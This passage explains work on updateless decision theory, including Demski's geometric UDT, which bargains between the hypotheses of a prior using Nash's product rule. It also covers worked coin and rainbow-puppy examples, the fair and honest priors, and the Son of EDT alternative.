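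The underlying disagreement is about how far an agent should trust its prior. The critic says the agent has no alternative to trusting it, because the prior is the most accurate description of the world the agent can give. Demski answers that people often trust beliefs they can't yet write down. For example, Alice may think Bob's opinion about a horse race is better than hers without knowing what it is, and she may think the same of the opinion she will hold next year.

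### A bargain between hypotheses

In *Geometric UDT*, Demski treats the hypotheses in a prior as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the agent does what an updating agent would do. Otherwise it considers the policies that are better for the parties than this fallback, and picks the one with the largest product of their gains. John Nash proposed this rule for bargaining between people.

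In the nosy neighbours case, the fallback is to make what people turn out to value. This gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. Making more rainbows would mean making fewer puppies, so no policy is better for both hypotheses, and the AI stays with the fallback. The average is 95 instead of 100, but the AI no longer ignores what people want.

Demski's 2024 essay gives an example where the parties do trade. Omega will come five times about the same coin, and the agent has $500. The parties, one for each side of the coin, bargain over how many times the agent will pay, and each would be left with nothing if they disagreed. If the agent pays k times, it ends up with 500 − 100k dollars on tails and 500 + 10,000k dollars on heads.

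| Times the agent pays | Money after tails | Money after heads | Product (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4.2 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6.15 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6.1 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4.05 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops, where an ordinary updateless agent would have paid five times.

With refusal as the fallback, any payment would be ruled out, because tails starts with $500 and gets nothing in return. For the same reason, geometric UDT refuses in Nesov's game if heads and tails count as separate hypotheses, though it pays in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, where both gain. If the coin and Omega's offer belong to a single hypothesis, paying is worth 4,950 to that hypothesis, so the agent also pays in Nesov's game. Demski suggests weighting each gain by the hypothesis's probability so that the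 result depends less on how we divide up the prior, but a loss under tails would still rule out paying.

The agent doesn't abandon its plans under this proposal. Whenever no other policy would be better for everyone in the bargain, the chosen policy is also the best one by some prior. For the rainbows and puppies, that prior gives rainbows 9/19 and puppies 10/19, which makes every policy in the table equally good. Demski calls this the "fair" prior and the original one the "honest" prior. The agent is consistent over time if it always judges by the fair prior. It gives up five points by the honest prior, and it could foresee that loss from the start.

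The proposal fails if two hypotheses value policies in exactly opposite ways. Neither can gain unless the other loses, so the product of the gains is always zero, even when some policy would help every other hypothesis. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, the agent follows the fallback and is an updating agent again. A reader found another flaw, which is easier to fix. Multiplying two losses gives a positive number, so the rule must exclude policies that leave any hypothesis worse off.

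A more basic objection is that the AI was right to make only rainbows. If people don't mind which world their values prevail in, it makes sense to produce whatever takes fewer resources. This assumes that the even odds describe what people value, in the way that someone might care equally about two things. Demski agrees with the objection in that case, but doesn't assume that the odds must be read that way. If people definitely value one of the two and don't know which, an AI that makes rainbows even after learning what they want has an even chance of giving them nothing they want.

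### How far back the prior should go

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) argues that this effort comes from expecting too much of consistency. An ordinary agent can usually correct its mistaken beliefs, but updatelessness amplifies them. If the prior also covers mathematics, the agent may follow a foolish strategy forever because it once had a mistaken belief about arithmetic.

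According to the essay, defenders of UDT need to specify when the prior begins. Some would start it before the agent existed, in case somebody studied its code while deciding whether to create it. The essay argues that the agent would then have had only pure reason to rely on, and that probably no prior short of near-perfect knowledge of the universe would be safe. The agent could instead start from when it knows the basic facts about the world. But then it might as well make its commitments at that moment, and it would need UDT only because it can't think of them all at once.

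The essay's preferred alternative is Son of EDT, an EDT agent that uses everything it currently knows to choose a policy for its future self. It would do well in Newcomb-like problems it could foresee, and its policy would rest on its evidence so far instead of on a guess made in ignorance. However, it gives up consistency with anything it would have wanted before choosing the policy.

An agent that can rewrite itself as soon as it starts running may still fix its policy while it knows almost nothing, and then it will have the same trouble as an updateless agent with a bad prior. The hope expressed in the essay is that an agent would have to do a good deal of mathematics before it saw any reason to rewrite itself, and could use what it had learned by then.
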